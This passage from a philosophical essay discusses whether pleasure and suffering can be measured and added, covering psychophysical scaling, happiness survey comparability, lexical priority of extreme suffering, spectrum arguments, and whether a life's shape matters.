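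We can get the scale by assuming that the intensity of each pain varies a little from one occasion to the next, that the variation follows a bell curve, and that its spread is the same for every pain. A 60% split then corresponds to a gap of about 0.25 between the average intensities, and a 69% split to a gap of about 0.50, with the spread of the differences as the unit. So we can give A, B and C values of roughly 0, 0.25 and 0.50, and the gap from A to C is the sum of the two smaller gaps. The psychologist Louis Thurstone developed this way of scaling judgements in the 1920s.

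On this model, two pains are equal if the person picks each half the time, and equality is transitive. The model would have failed if she had split 50–50 on A and B and 50–50 on B and C, but picked C over A 69 times, because no three numbers would have fitted those choices.

This is a good answer to the claim that no numbers could represent such comparisons, but a much weaker case for saying that the numbers measure pain. The numbers have no zero, and their unit differs from person to person. If someone else picks B over A 70 times, his gap is about 0.52, twice hers. As with the wine taster, we can't tell whether he feels more or is just better at telling his feelings apart.

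Persson could also reply that correct guesses don't always reflect a felt difference, because a signal might influence what someone says without changing how much she hurts. The percentages can't rule this out.

### The same pleasure at double speed

Bentham's method also assumes that feelings fill time continuously, so that we can add up their intensity from moment to moment. The philosopher Alexander Pruss thinks this leads to a contradiction. In *Pleasure and pain are discrete* (2016), he imagines three people who come into existence at one o'clock. Alice lives for an hour and feels the same pleasure throughout. Bob lives for two hours, each exactly like Alice's. Chuck has all of Bob's experiences at double speed, so he lives for one hour.

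Pruss assumes the following about hedonic value:

- Two lives with the same stream of experiences are equally good, even if one runs faster.
- Two lives that occupy the same period, with the same pleasure or pain at every moment, are equally good.
- If one life is as good as another, and that one is as good as a third, then all three are equally good.
- Having the same pleasant experience twice is better than having it once. (If it gets boring the second time, it isn't the same experience.)

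Bob and Chuck have the same stream of experiences, so their lives are equally good. Alice and Chuck live through the same hour, and since the pleasure never changes, Chuck feels at every moment exactly what Alice feels, so their lives are equally good too. Alice's life must then be as good as Bob's. But Bob has the same pleasant experience twice, so his life should be better.

Pruss concludes that pleasure can't be continuous and must come in a finite number of pieces. If Alice's hour contains 3,600 pieces, for example, Bob's two hours contain 7,200. Chuck then fits 7,200 pieces into his one hour, so he and Alice no longer match at every moment. This doesn't help the sceptic much, because we could count the pieces.

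Defenders of continuous pleasure can avoid the contradiction by saying which clock they are using. If the pleasure has an intensity of 3 and we count minutes on an ordinary clock, Alice gets 180, Bob gets 360 and Chuck gets 180. Accepting these totals means rejecting the assumption that speed makes no difference. If we count the minutes as Chuck experiences them, he gets 360, and we have to reject the assumption that lives are equally good whenever they match at every moment.

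Ordinary time fits Bentham's method more naturally, but it implies that doubling a mind's speed halves the value of its experiences even if they feel the same. A commenter on Pruss's post suggested that people would judge their own lives by their internal clocks. The commenter also doubted that anyone could have the same experiences at twice the speed, since a record played too fast sounds very different.

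In *Welfare and felt duration*, Mogensen agrees that it seems intuitive to go by how long an experience lasts for the person having it. But he argues that no known account of this "subjective duration" makes it a plausible measure of how good or bad an experience is, and that some plausible accounts suggest it doesn't matter in itself. This favours using clock time, despite the odd result for Chuck. Pruss's argument shows that defenders of measurement must choose between subjective duration and clock time, but not that pleasure can't be measured.

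### Whether happiness and suffering share a scale

Even if each person's pleasures and pains have amounts, we couldn't say that a population contains more happiness than suffering overall without the single shared ratio scale that Knutsson asks for. Without that scale, a thousand people would have two thousand units, one for each person's happiness and one for each person's suffering, and the total would depend on how we converted between them.

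Knutsson suggests that it might not make sense to say that someone's happiness is five times as great as her suffering, even if we could say that one happiness was twice as great as another. Similarly, having close relationships may be good for someone and being deceived may be bad for her, but it hardly makes sense to say that she has close relationships five times as much as she is deceived.

Simmons (1986), in *The Quantification of 'Happiness' in Utilitarianism*, also concludes that pleasure and suffering can't go on the same scale. He therefore divides utilitarianism into one part about increasing pleasure and another about reducing suffering. When the two conflict, we have to weigh them against each other, much as we might weigh suffering against injustice.

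Moen's dimensionalism implies the opposite, since on his theory pleasure and pain meet at a single point of indifference. But a shared zero doesn't establish a shared unit. If someone has savings in dollars and debts in yen, zero is worth nothing in either currency, but we can't tell whether her savings cover her debts until we know the exchange rate.

The exchange rate in the duration method comes from asking a person when a pain and a pleasure together are exactly as good as nothing. Knutsson doubts that the answer describes a psychological fact. He thinks it partly expresses the person's judgment of how bad the pain is and how good the pleasure is. If he is right, two people could agree about everything a wild animal feels and still disagree about whether it has more happiness than suffering, because they disagree about which lives are worth living.

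Brain scans wouldn't settle whether feelings can be measured. Before a scan could show that one animal's suffering was twice as great as another's happiness, someone would have to decide which brain activity counts as twice as much. Knutsson makes this point about the "hedonometer", an imaginary instrument for measuring pleasure and pain. To calibrate it, someone would already have to know how much pleasure or pain each reading stands for.

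In a passage that Knutsson quotes, the philosopher Derek Parfit accepted that these comparisons involve values but didn't conclude that they were arbitrary. For Parfit, a pleasure is greater than a pain if the nature of the two experiences gives us reason to choose having both over having neither. It might be worth enduring intense cold on a mountain, for example, to see a sublime view. He thought such comparisons were very imprecise but often true.

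Parfit's account is a reasonable way to keep talking about totals. But people often argue that a life is worth living because its happiness outweighs its suffering, and on his account, "the happiness outweighs the suffering" already means that it would be worth having both. The total summarises that judgement, so it can't be independent evidence for it.

### Choosing a unit for each person

Adding different people's preferences raises a similar problem, since each person's decision utilities have their own unit and zero. A planner first has to put everyone's utilities on a common scale, and critics of utilitarianism complain that any way of doing this is arbitrary.

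One popular rule assigns 0 to each person's worst option and 1 to her best. Suppose Ann and Ben can go to the cinema, go to a museum or stay at home. Ann's utilities are 10 for the cinema, 4 for the museum and 0 for staying at home. Ben's are 5, 10 and 0. To apply the rule, we divide all the utilities by 10, and the cinema then has the highest total.

Then somebody suggests a trip to the Arctic. Ann gives it 20, while Ben likes it no better than staying at home. The trip is now Ann's best option, so the rule divides all her numbers by 20 instead of 10.

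| Option | Total before the Arctic suggestion | Total after it |
|---|---|---|
| Cinema | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| Museum | 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 | 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 |
| Staying at home | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Arctic trip | Not available | 1 + 0 = 1 |

The museum now wins, although neither of them has changed their mind about the cinema or the museum and they aren't going to the Arctic.

Another rule is to pick something everybody can have, such as a glass of wine, and set its value at 1 for each person. But someone who doesn't care about wine values it at 0, and no rescaling turns 0 into 1. For someone who dislikes it, we would have to multiply by a negative number, which would reverse all her preferences. A planner could instead imagine one perfectly sympathetic person who shares everyone's desires and weighs them, but the answer may then depend on that person's own preferences.

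Hedonists avoid this problem because they want to add feelings, not preferences, but they still need to say when two people's feelings are equal. If one brain uses ten times as many neurons as another to produce pleasure, we can't tell from the anatomy whether it produces ten times as much pleasure.

We compare people's feelings in everyday life. A parent can see that a child with a broken arm is in more pain than a child with a scraped knee, partly by imagining themselves in each child's place. This works reasonably well because the children have similar bodies and reactions. It gives us a ranking and perhaps a rough sense of how large the differences are, but no unit of measurement, and it becomes less reliable as minds become less like ours.

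### Comparing answers to happiness surveys

Happiness surveys seem to compare people all the time. They ask people to rate their happiness or life satisfaction from 0 to 10, and researchers compare the averages. In one set of surveys, the average for life satisfaction was about 7.6 in Denmark and 6.6 in France. To take that difference of one point at face value, we need four conditions:

- The feelings or attitudes themselves come in amounts.
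- Each step on the questionnaire stands for the same change in feeling.
- A person uses the scale in the same way over time.
- Different people use it in the same way.

One reason to expect people to use the scale similarly is that they want researchers to understand them. Nobody tells them what a 10 means, so they have to guess how others will read it. The obvious guess is that the ends stand for the best and worst that people actually experience, with equal steps in between.

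Some evidence suggests that people treat the steps on a rating scale as equal. The economist Andrew Oswald asked people to mark how tall they were for their gender on a line from "very short" to "very tall". The marks correlated with their measured height at 0.8, and the relationship was close to a straight line. The economist Bernard van Praag asked people to place labels ranging from "very bad" to "very good" on a scale from 1 to 1,000, and they spaced the labels roughly evenly.

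Alan Krueger and David Schkade asked people about their moods twice, a week apart, and found that happy and unhappy people's answers changed by about the same amount. If each extra point stood for ten times as much happiness, the moods of people at 9 would have to change ten times as much as those of people at 8, which seems unlikely. But another study found that when only the ends of a five-point scale have labels, people see the steps near the ends as larger than those in the middle.

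Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik looked at whether people use the scale consistently over time. They studied Germans who had reported their life satisfaction for years and then picked one of nine sketches to show how it had changed. The sketches people chose matched the average pattern of their earlier answers. If people had gradually changed what they meant by a 7, the sketches would have matched only if errors in memory happened to hide the change. But Prati and Senik also found that people's current satisfaction affected how they remembered the past.

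The evidence on comparing people is more mixed. John Helliwell and colleagues studied immigrants to Canada from over 100 countries and found that their life satisfaction came to resemble that of other Canadians, wherever they had come from. This suggests that they all used the scale similarly, although they may have picked up Canadian habits of answering questions.

Viola Angelini and colleagues instead asked people across Europe to rate the lives of the same fictional characters. In earlier data, 64% of Danes but only 16% of the French had called themselves "very satisfied". The gap disappeared when the researchers used the character ratings to adjust for differences in how people answered.

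The adjustment assumes that everyone agrees about how well the characters' lives are going. About 30% of Germans thought that one character, a widower with heart problems and a supportive family, was satisfied or very satisfied, while another 30% thought he was dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. They probably disagreed about his life more than about the meaning of "satisfied". This weakens the case for the adjustment, but it doesn't show that Danes and the French use the scale in the same way.

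None of this does much to show that happiness comes in amounts. People find it natural to say that a bath of acid would be at least twice as bad as a stubbed toe, and only about 1% decline to answer questions about their happiness, but a sceptic can reply that people will give numbers to all sorts of things. Oswald could check his participants' answers with a tape measure, but there is no equivalent instrument for happiness. The study of moods also assumes that we can compare the size of one person's mood swings with another's, which the sceptic denies.

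Even if all four conditions hold, they only justify comparing differences and averages. We still don't know which answer on the questionnaire corresponds to the hedonic zero, so we can't say whether a country has more happiness than suffering.

### Judgements that don't need amounts

Even if the sceptics are right, we can still say that a burn hurts more than a pinprick. If Persson's argument is sound, we can't treat every pair of close feelings as a tie, but we could leave those pairs unranked and compare only feelings that differ noticeably.

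A ranking is also enough when one option is better in every respect. If one treatment hurts less than another at every stage, we can prefer it without adding anything up. We can also prefer a treatment that causes the same pain for half as long, since Persson accepts that we can measure duration. If we can rank feelings across people, we can sometimes compare groups too. Suppose Ann has a burn, Ben and Chloe have identical headaches, and Diana has an itch. If the burn is worse than the headaches and the headaches are worse than the itch, then Ann and Ben are worse off than Chloe and Diana. But we can't decide from a ranking whether to relieve one person's burn or ten people's headaches.

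Rough trade-offs can sometimes be enough to make a decision. For example, an operation might cause two hours of severe pain but prevent 100 hours of moderate pain. The patient may not be able to say exactly how much worse the severe pain is, but she might be sure that she would accept at least 5 hours of moderate pain to avoid one hour of severe pain, and no more than 20. The operation is then as bad as 10 to 40 hours of moderate pain, so she should have it. If it prevented only 30 hours, her answer would depend on which trade-off she chose within that range.

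A strict sceptic would treat 5 and 20 only as descriptions of the trades the patient would make, not as estimates of a hidden ratio between the pains. These numbers help her only if she would make those trades consistently as the hours add up. Someone who thinks no amount of moderate pain is as bad as an hour of severe pain couldn't give an upper limit.

Some philosophers have tried to build a version of utilitarianism on rankings alone. Knutsson describes one on which we should improve the worst moment of experience in the world. We only need a ranking to follow it, but we would have to put the slightest relief for the worst-off person ahead of curing a million people whose pain was nearly as bad. Another version avoids such results by making fewer recommendations, and often doesn't settle which policy to choose.

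The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart suggested that we could also compare whole outcomes without adding up the happiness in them. We would imagine all the consequences of each choice and ask which we would prefer if we were benevolent. Knutsson thinks people can do this well or badly, depending on how much they know and how consistent they are, but that careful people could still reach very different conclusions. Two of them could imagine the same year of chronic illness and disagree about whether its good days made up for its bad ones, even if both were right about how each day felt.

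## The view that some suffering outweighs any amount of pleasure

Someone can accept that feelings have amounts and still think that no amount of happiness makes up for the worst suffering. If a week of torture scores −2 billion and a concert scores +20, then 100 million concerts cancel the torture. People who find this absurd may think that torture belongs to a class of suffering that comes before everything else, rather than that its score should be lower. On this view, pleasure only matters when two outcomes contain equal amounts of that suffering.

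Philosophers call this *lexical priority*, after the order of words in a dictionary. "Azure" comes before "baby" because of its first letter, and the later letters make no difference.

The idea is old. Rachels quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher Francis Hutcheson, who thought that no intensity or duration of bodily pleasure could equal the worth of improving one's soul by knowledge. Sidgwick's contemporary Gurney held that torture and moderate pain are incommensurable, which Rachels takes to mean that any duration of torture is worse than any duration of moderate pain. Hutcheson was comparing pleasures with each other and Gurney was comparing pains, whereas the recent debate is mainly about whether pleasure can make up for pain.

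### The extra premise

Aaron, a utilitarian who writes on the EA Forum, argues that nobody has shown that every feeling corresponds to a finite number, such as −2 for a papercut or −2 billion for a week of torture. In a later essay he lists what he takes to be the core commitments of total utilitarianism:

1. Whether an action is right depends only on its consequences.
2. The only consequences that matter in themselves are how good or bad experiences feel.
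3. Equal feelings matter equally, whoever has them.
4. The value of an outcome is the sum of the wellbeing in it.
5. The best outcome is the one with the largest sum.

Many utilitarians infer that enough happiness can offset any suffering. He thinks this inference needs a further premise, that wellbeing behaves like the real numbers, the numbers on the ordinary number line. That premise includes the Archimedean assumption that enough of a small good outweighs any bad, so enough concerts would offset the torture.

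He describes another way to add up wellbeing, which shows that the five commitments don't imply this. Each outcome is represented by a pair (*S*, *H*), where *S* is the number of episodes of extreme suffering and *H* is the total of everything else. Outcomes are combined by adding each part separately, so (1, 20) and (0, 15) make (1, 35). The outcome with the smaller *S* is better, and if *S* is equal, the one with the larger *H* is better.

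On this view, everyone counts equally and an extra pleasure always improves an outcome. But (1, *H*) is worse than (0, 0) however large *H* is, so no amount of happiness makes up for one episode of extreme suffering.

The argument works if "sum" can mean any way of combining wellbeing that treats people equally and gives a better result when someone is better off. A utilitarian could reply that by "sum" she means an ordinary sum of real numbers. One commenter on the essay said that the word "utilitarian" is useful only for picking out people who think that enough good can offset any bad. On that definition, the extra premise is part of the fourth commitment, but it still needs a defence.

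Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives rational agents real-valued utilities, but it can't refute the view that some suffering outweighs any amount of pleasure, because it assumes that the view is false. The theorem assumes continuity, which implies that some gamble between a concert and torture is exactly as good as a quiet evening. Someone who gives extreme suffering lexical priority thinks that any chance of torture, however small, makes the gamble worse than the quiet evening.

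### What real numbers can and can't represent

Real numbers can sometimes represent a lexical ranking. If *S* counts episodes, we can give each outcome the value

−*S* + *H* / (2 + 2|*H*|),

where |*H*| is the size of *H* without its sign. The fraction always lies between −½ and ½, so it never makes up for a difference of 1 in *S*. A world with no extreme suffering but 999 units of ordinary misery, (0, −999), gets −0.4995. A world with one episode and 999 units of pleasure, (1, 999), gets −0.5005, which is correctly lower.

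But these values aren't additive. One unit of pleasure has a value of 0.25, while two units have a value of about 0.33 rather than 0.5. No additive real-valued scale could represent this view. If each episode of extreme suffering contributed −*a* and each unit of pleasure contributed *b*, then more than *a*/*b* units of pleasure would outweigh an episode.

If extreme suffering varies continuously, for example in how long it lasts, real numbers can't represent the ranking, as the economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954. To see why, let *x* measure how far an outcome avoids extreme suffering and *y* how good it is in other respects. Both can take any value from 0 to 1, and *x* has lexical priority. Suppose a real-valued function *u* gave better outcomes higher numbers.

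1. For every *x*, the outcome (*x*, 1) is better than (*x*, 0). So there is a gap on the number line between *u*(*x*, 0) and *u*(*x*, 1).
2. If *x*′ is larger than *x*, then (*x*′, 0) is better than (*x*, 1). So the gap for *x*′ lies entirely above the gap for *x*, and no two gaps overlap.
3. Every gap contains a fraction, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers. We can therefore choose a different fraction for each value of *x*.
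4. This is impossible, because there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions. We can arrange all the fractions in an endless list, but any list of the real numbers leaves some out.

So this ordering of pairs has no utility function, which in this literature has to assign each option a single real number. *Continuous Representations of Preferences by Means of Two Continuous Functions* (2024) uses the same ordering as an example of a ranking without one.

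### Pairs and surreal numbers

Pairs of numbers represent the ranking easily, and they also work for decisions under risk. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) sets out Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem that preferences which are complete and transitive and satisfy independence still have expected utilities, even if they violate continuity. These utilities may be lists of numbers, which we compare from the first entry to the last until we find a difference. Suppose an outing is worth 20 and carries a one in a thousand chance of an episode of extreme suffering. Its expected value is the pair (0.001, 20).

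Von Neumann and Morgenstern had briefly considered lexicographic utility themselves, according to *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025).

Surreal numbers, which the mathematician John Conway discovered, can replace the pair (*S*, *H*) with a single number. They include all the real numbers and also ω, which is larger than every whole number. The pair becomes *H* − ω*S*. One episode of extreme suffering with a million units of pleasure is worth 1,000,000 − ω. This is below every real number but greater than −ω, the value of the episode without the pleasure.

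This distinction can't be made with ordinary infinity, because adding a million to −∞ gives −∞ again. Chen and Rubio give the example of three coin tosses, each with an infinite prize on heads. On tails, their utilities are 10,000, 0 and −10,000. With ordinary infinity, all three tosses have the same expected utility. With ω as the prize, they are worth ω/2 + 5,000, ω/2 and ω/2 − 5,000, which puts them in the obvious order.

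So we can give up real numbers and still do arithmetic with surreal numbers. But surreal arithmetic doesn't show that nothing can offset torture. Chen and Rubio point out that ω − ω is 0, so a pleasure worth ω would cancel suffering worth −ω. Whether such a pleasure exists depends on what pleasure and suffering are like, not on the number system.

### Refusing the trade

Aaron's positive case rests on what a perfectly rational person would choose for herself. This person knows exactly how every experience would feel, cares only about her own pleasure and suffering, and will live through every life in the outcome she chooses. Someone offers her 70 years of the worst conceivable torture, followed by as much happiness as she likes. Aaron thinks she would refuse, as he would.

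He trusts this reaction partly because he thinks people in comfort underestimate suffering. He once went hungry for five days on a backpacking trip and tried to memorise how bad it felt, because he expected to forget. In a podcast debate, Daniel Filan replied that pains can be worse than we normally appreciate and still be possible to offset, and Aaron agreed. Filan also objected that real suffering changes people, perhaps permanently, so someone might refuse because the torture would damage their ability to enjoy the happiness. He preferred to ask about gambles, and said he would accept a small enough chance of any bad outcome in return for a large enough chance of something good.

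We also can't tell from a refusal whether no amount of happiness would be enough, or whether enough would just be more than the person can imagine. If she is equally sure about refusing 10^10 and 10^100 years of bliss, her certainty may not depend on the numbers. The utilitarian blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, notes that people will pay about the same to save 2,000 birds as 200,000. Such insensitivity to numbers makes the refusal weak evidence that the suffering outweighs *any* amount of happiness, though it doesn't show that the refusal is a mistake.

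The essay tries to make the step to "any amount" seem less abrupt by proposing that the happiness needed to offset suffering grows without limit as the suffering approaches a threshold. Beyond the threshold, no amount is enough. For example, suppose the threshold is at intensity 5, and offsetting an intensity of *s* takes *s*/(5 − *s*) units of happiness. An intensity of 4 then takes 4 units, 4.9 takes 49, and 4.99 takes 499.

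The amount of pleasure needed to offset suffering can grow without limit as the suffering gets worse, yet still be finite at every intensity. For example, if offsetting suffering of intensity *s* takes *s*² units of pleasure, severe enough suffering takes more than any number you name, but some finite amount is always enough. So a utilitarian can agree that worse suffering needs ever more compensation without accepting any lexical priority.

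### A chain from torture to discomfort

The main objection to lexical views starts with one person in water at 200 degrees, which counts as torture. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that it would be worse for 100 people to be in water at 199.99 degrees, worse still for 10,000 people to be in water at 199.98 degrees, and so on. If the temperatures are in Fahrenheit, the sequence can stop at 110 degrees, an uncomfortably hot bath.

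| Steps taken | Temperature | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 199.99 | 100 |
| 2 | 199.98 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 190.00 | 10^2,000 |
| 9,000 | 110.00 | 10^18,000 |

If every step makes things worse, the hot baths at the end are worse than the torture at the start. The argument has two premises:

- **Replacement:** making a pain very slightly milder while inflicting it on vastly more people makes things worse.
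- **Transitivity:** "worse than" is transitive, so a series of changes for the worse ends in a worse outcome.

So far this only concerns pains. But suppose one concert makes up for one uncomfortably hot bath. Then 10^18,000 concerts make up for all the baths. The torture is less bad than the baths, so the same concerts make up for the torture too. To avoid this while accepting the chain, someone would have to say that no amount of pleasure makes up even for a hot bath, which is far more extreme than the view we started with. (The argument also assumes that adding the same concerts to two outcomes doesn't change which is worse.)

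### A threshold

Someone who represents outcomes by pairs has to reject Replacement at some step. Suppose extreme suffering begins at 160 degrees. Then one person in water at 160.00 degrees is worse than any number of people in water at 159.99 degrees, though no one could feel the difference.

Bentham's Bulldog makes this harder to accept by varying how long the pain lasts. The argument starts with ten minutes of pain at the threshold. Each step shortens the pain by a second and inflicts it on 100,000 times as many people, until each pain lasts one second. The final step replaces each one-second pain with ten minutes of imperceptibly milder pain. If every step makes things worse, then enough of the milder pain is worse than the original, so a defender of the threshold has to say that at least one step doesn't. Either taking a second off a pain can matter more than inflicting it on 100,000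 times as many people, or an imperceptible drop in intensity can matter more than making the pain 600 times as long. The essay's author says he doesn't know whether a nanosecond of extreme suffering would count.

A threshold also has strange consequences for suffering just below it. A commenter on the essay compared these two futures:

- Someone suffers extremely for 70 years, and then a trillion people and a trillion pigs live happy lives.
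- Someone suffers extremely for an hour less than 70 years, and then a trillion people and a trillion pigs spend their lives just below the threshold.

On the lexical view, the second future is better because it contains an hour less of extreme suffering. Many people are drawn to the view because they want to avoid vast amounts of suffering, yet here it recommends a future that contains them. The author called this an important point. He suggested that pains just below the threshold might feel radically different from those above it, but conceded that if they feel nearly the same, his claim is more or less refuted.

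Agony could differ in kind from ordinary pain. A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's post argued that a speck of dust in the eye and torture activate different nerve fibres and brain circuits, so no number of specks adds up to agony. He compared this to radio waves, which can't knock an electron loose however many there are, though a single gamma ray can.

The comparison shows that many weak causes may fail to produce a particular effect. But the claim is that the specks are worse in total, not that they produce agony in anyone, and a trillion radio waves can carry more energy than one gamma ray. The point about nerves would be more damaging if it showed that no pains exist between discomfort and agony, because the chain would then be missing a link. Such a gap seems unlikely, since people report pains of many intermediate strengths.

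### Vagueness

A defender of lexical priority might say that extreme suffering has no exact starting point. No precise number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, yet some people are bald. Water at 200 degrees might clearly cause extreme suffering and water at 110 degrees clearly not, even if there is no fact about the exact temperature at which extreme suffering begins.

Bentham's Bulldog denies, mostly by appeal to intuition, that it could be vague whether something is infinitely bad. A vague threshold would also be harder to accept than the vagueness of baldness, which we don't mind because one hair hardly matters. If it is vague whether 155 degrees is above the threshold, it is also vague whether one person at 155 degrees is worse than a trillion people at 140 degrees, and someone who can help only one group still has to choose. Vagueness would explain why we can't find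 the step where Replacement fails, but Replacement would still fail at whichever step we drew the line.

The analogy with baldness also doesn't show that the chain itself contains a fallacy. Arguments about baldness rely on changes that seem to make no difference, such as losing one hair. But each step in the chain is supposed to make things worse, as Rachels points out about a similar chain.

### Denying transitivity

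Rachels would accept each step but deny that the steps together imply the conclusion. In one of his chains, which consists of pleasures, life A is a year of ecstasy, life B is 100 years of slightly less intense pleasure, and life C is 10,000 years of pleasure slightly less intense than B's. After 25 steps we reach life Z, 10^50 years of experience only just better than unconsciousness, or "the pleasures of muzak and potatoes".

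He thinks that each life is better than the one before, because living 100 times as long is worth a slight loss of intensity. But he doesn't think that Z is better than A. He explains that differences in intensity matter much more once they are large. Neighbouring lives are close in intensity, so their ranking depends on duration, whereas the ranking of A and Z depends on intensity.

Nobody can picture 10^50 years, so Rachels also describes a series of nine headaches. The first is five minutes of agonising migraine and the last is a day of mild pain. Each headache lasts about twice as long as the one before and is somewhat less painful. He thinks each is worse overall than the one before, yet most of the migraine sufferers he asked would choose the day of mild pain over the five minutes of migraine.

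This is easier to imagine, but it is also easier to explain with ordinary numbers. A day is 288 times as long as five minutes. If the migraine is 1,000 times as intense as the mild headache, five minutes of migraine are worse than a day of mild headache, and the sufferers are right. But then at least one of the eight steps must reduce the intensity by a larger factor than it increases the duration, and that step makes things better. Rachels needs the added time to outweigh the reduction in intensity at every step, and "somewhat less bad" doesn't guarantee this.

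Rachels also discusses an argument that adding up pain leads to the opposite conclusion about his long chain. Suppose a million years of mild pain are worse than three seconds of agony, and that a period of pain is as bad as its three-second parts put together. A year contains about 10 million such parts, so 10^13 years of mild pain are worse than a year of agony. (Rachels says 10 billion, about a thousand times too many, but the error doesn't affect the argument.) He accepts a version of the claim about parts and finds the comparison with three seconds too hard to judge directly. He rejects the claim about three seconds because he is more confident that no finite period of mild pain is worse than a year of agony. So he also believes in lexical differences, but only between pains that are far apart in intensity.

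Giving up transitivity has several costs.

- **We lose numbers altogether.** Real numbers, pairs and surreal numbers all come in an order. If A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A, no assignment of such numbers is possible. Rachels accepts this and concludes that there is no complete ranking of outcomes, even an ordinal one.
- **Improving the parts may not improve the whole.** Take the same circle, and compare having A and B with having B and C. Since A is better than B and B is better than C, the first combination seems better. But both contain B, and C is better than A, so the second seems better too. Bentham's Bulldog gives this example.
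- **People can lose money by following their preferences.** Someone who has A would pay a penny to swap it for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to get A back. Rachels replies that a rational person who knew that all three were available would refuse one of the swaps, even for something better. But then whether she should swap A for C depends on what else is on offer, not just on A and C.

Denying transitivity also still leaves a sharp line, though it was supposed to avoid this kind of sensitivity to tiny differences. Compared directly with A, B is better and Z isn't, so somewhere in the pleasure chain a life that is better than A is followed by one that isn't. Bentham's Bulldog credits the philosopher Theron Pummer with a more general version, in which some level of pain can be worse than agony if enough people have it, but a slightly lower level can't be, however many people have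 it.

A threshold therefore seems a better choice for someone who wants to keep lexical priority. It conflicts with Replacement at one point, but it preserves a complete ranking. Someone who finds the threshold unbelievable can accept that enough hot baths are worse than torture, which is also hard to believe. But our intuitions about 10^18,000 people are probably less reliable than our intuitions about 160.00 and 159.99 degrees.

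### Tiny chances of extreme suffering

Suppose staying at home carries a 1.0 in a million chance of extreme suffering, while going to the beach carries a 1.1 in a million chance and is worth 20 units of pleasure. If avoiding extreme suffering has lexical priority over pleasure, you should stay at home. If the chances were reversed, you should go, even if you hated the beach. Pleasure would only matter when the chances were exactly equal, which almost never happens. One commenter on the essay complained that we would even have to choose between chocolate and vanilla ice cream by comparing their risks of extreme suffering.

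Sidgwick raised a similar objection to Gurney. He didn't find that cautious people would accept any amount of moderate pain to avoid the smallest extra risk of agony. Rachels isn't persuaded, partly because everyone tends to disregard small chances. He adds that a normal life might include moments of ecstasy, which could make up for a slight risk of agony. This last reply helps someone who thinks the greatest pleasures are in the same class as the worst pains, but not someone who thinks no pleasure makes up for extreme suffering.

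Aaron accepts, though not comfortably, that small chances matter. In the debate with Filan, he said he would definitely refuse a 1% chance of living the life of one of the worst-off factory-farmed animals in return for great pleasure. He had no strong intuition about a one in a million chance, and a chance of one in 100 trillion felt like something that wouldn't happen. But he thought this last gamble was morally equivalent to one individual suffering while 100 trillion enjoyed themselves, and he trusted his intuitions about the case with many individuals more. Filan trusted intuitions about gambles more, because people take small risks all the time and rarely decide whether to make one person suffer for the sake of many others.

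An argument from the philosopher Michael Huemer, which Bentham's Bulldog adapts, shows the difficulty with ignoring chances below some tiny level. Let *N* be an enormous number. You can either spare everyone on Earth a stubbed toe or take a 1 in *N* chance of preventing one torture. Sparing the toes seems better. Now suppose people face the same choice in *N* galaxies, none of which affects the others. If sparing the toes is better in each galaxy, it seems better to do it in all of them. But if everyone instead took the chance of preventing a torture, they would prevent one on average, and if the chances are independent, they would have about a 63% chance of preventing at least one. So preventing enough stubbed toes is better than having a good chance of preventing torture.

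A defender of lexical priority can reject the first step and prefer the 1 in *N* chance. She can't simply treat that chance as zero, because together the chances are far from negligible.

Another commenter suggested that lexical priority is more plausible if our probabilities are imprecise. Suppose all we can say is that the chance of extreme suffering is between 1 and 2 in a million, whether we stay at home or go to the beach. Then neither option is clearly safer, and we could choose the more pleasant one. The same reasoning would apply to many everyday choices, but not to those where one option is clearly safer, even by a tiny amount.

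Any future with people or animals in it has some chance of containing extreme suffering, and a future without them has none. So a lexical view seems to imply that an empty world would be better than even a wonderful future. The essay replies that nobody could remove all sentient life and keep it from coming back. It adds that moral uncertainty and cooperation with people who disagree are reasons not to act on the view in destructive ways, and that ordinary utilitarians would also prefer an empty world to one with enough misery. A critic answered that whether anyone could bring about an empty world doesn't affect whether it would be better. Ordinary utilitarians prefer an empty world only when suffering exceeds happiness overall, whereas on the lexical view a single expected episode of extreme suffering is enough.

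## From moments of feeling to the value of a whole life

Suppose every moment of a life has a number for how good or bad it feels. The simplest way to get a number for the whole life is to add these up. If *h*(*t*) is a person's hedonic state at time *t*, the value of her life is

*V* = ∫ *h*(*t*) *dt*, taken from birth to death.

This extends Bentham's sum for an episode to a lifetime. Someone who spends 60 years at an average of 5 and 20 years at an average of −2 gets 300 − 40 = 260. Besides a scale with a real zero, the rule needs three assumptions:

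- **Separability:** what an hour adds to a life doesn't depend on what happens before or after it.
- **Irrelevance of order:** the same moments in a different order make an equally good life.
- **Hedonism:** two lives that feel the same are equally good.

### Rising and falling lives

Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, compares two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood, a troubled youth and early struggles, followed by success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, followed by a disastrous midlife and a miserable old age. For every moment in one life there is an equally good or bad moment in the other. Four stretches of twenty years might average −3, −1, 2 and 4 a year in the rising life, and 4, 2, −1 and −3 in the falling one. Both lives total 40, but Velleman thinks most people would say that the rising life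 is better. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life’s Shape*, calls the claim that lives are better when they slope upwards the "shape of a life hypothesis".

Someone who adds up moments could reply that people don't imagine equal totals. They may picture a retirement that is more enjoyable because it follows years of hardship, which would give the improving life more total happiness. Velleman doubts this. He thinks people asked to explain their preference would just say that it's better for a life to improve than to get worse.

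Velleman doesn't think good things count for more simply because they come late. He suspects that a politician offered ten years of success in either his thirties or his fifties, and told nothing else about his life, wouldn't care which he got. The politician would care if the later success ended a long climb and the earlier one came just before a collapse. How the events are connected also matters. Winning an election makes years of campaigning worthwhile, while winning the lottery makes them superfluous, even if the politician is equally well off afterwards.

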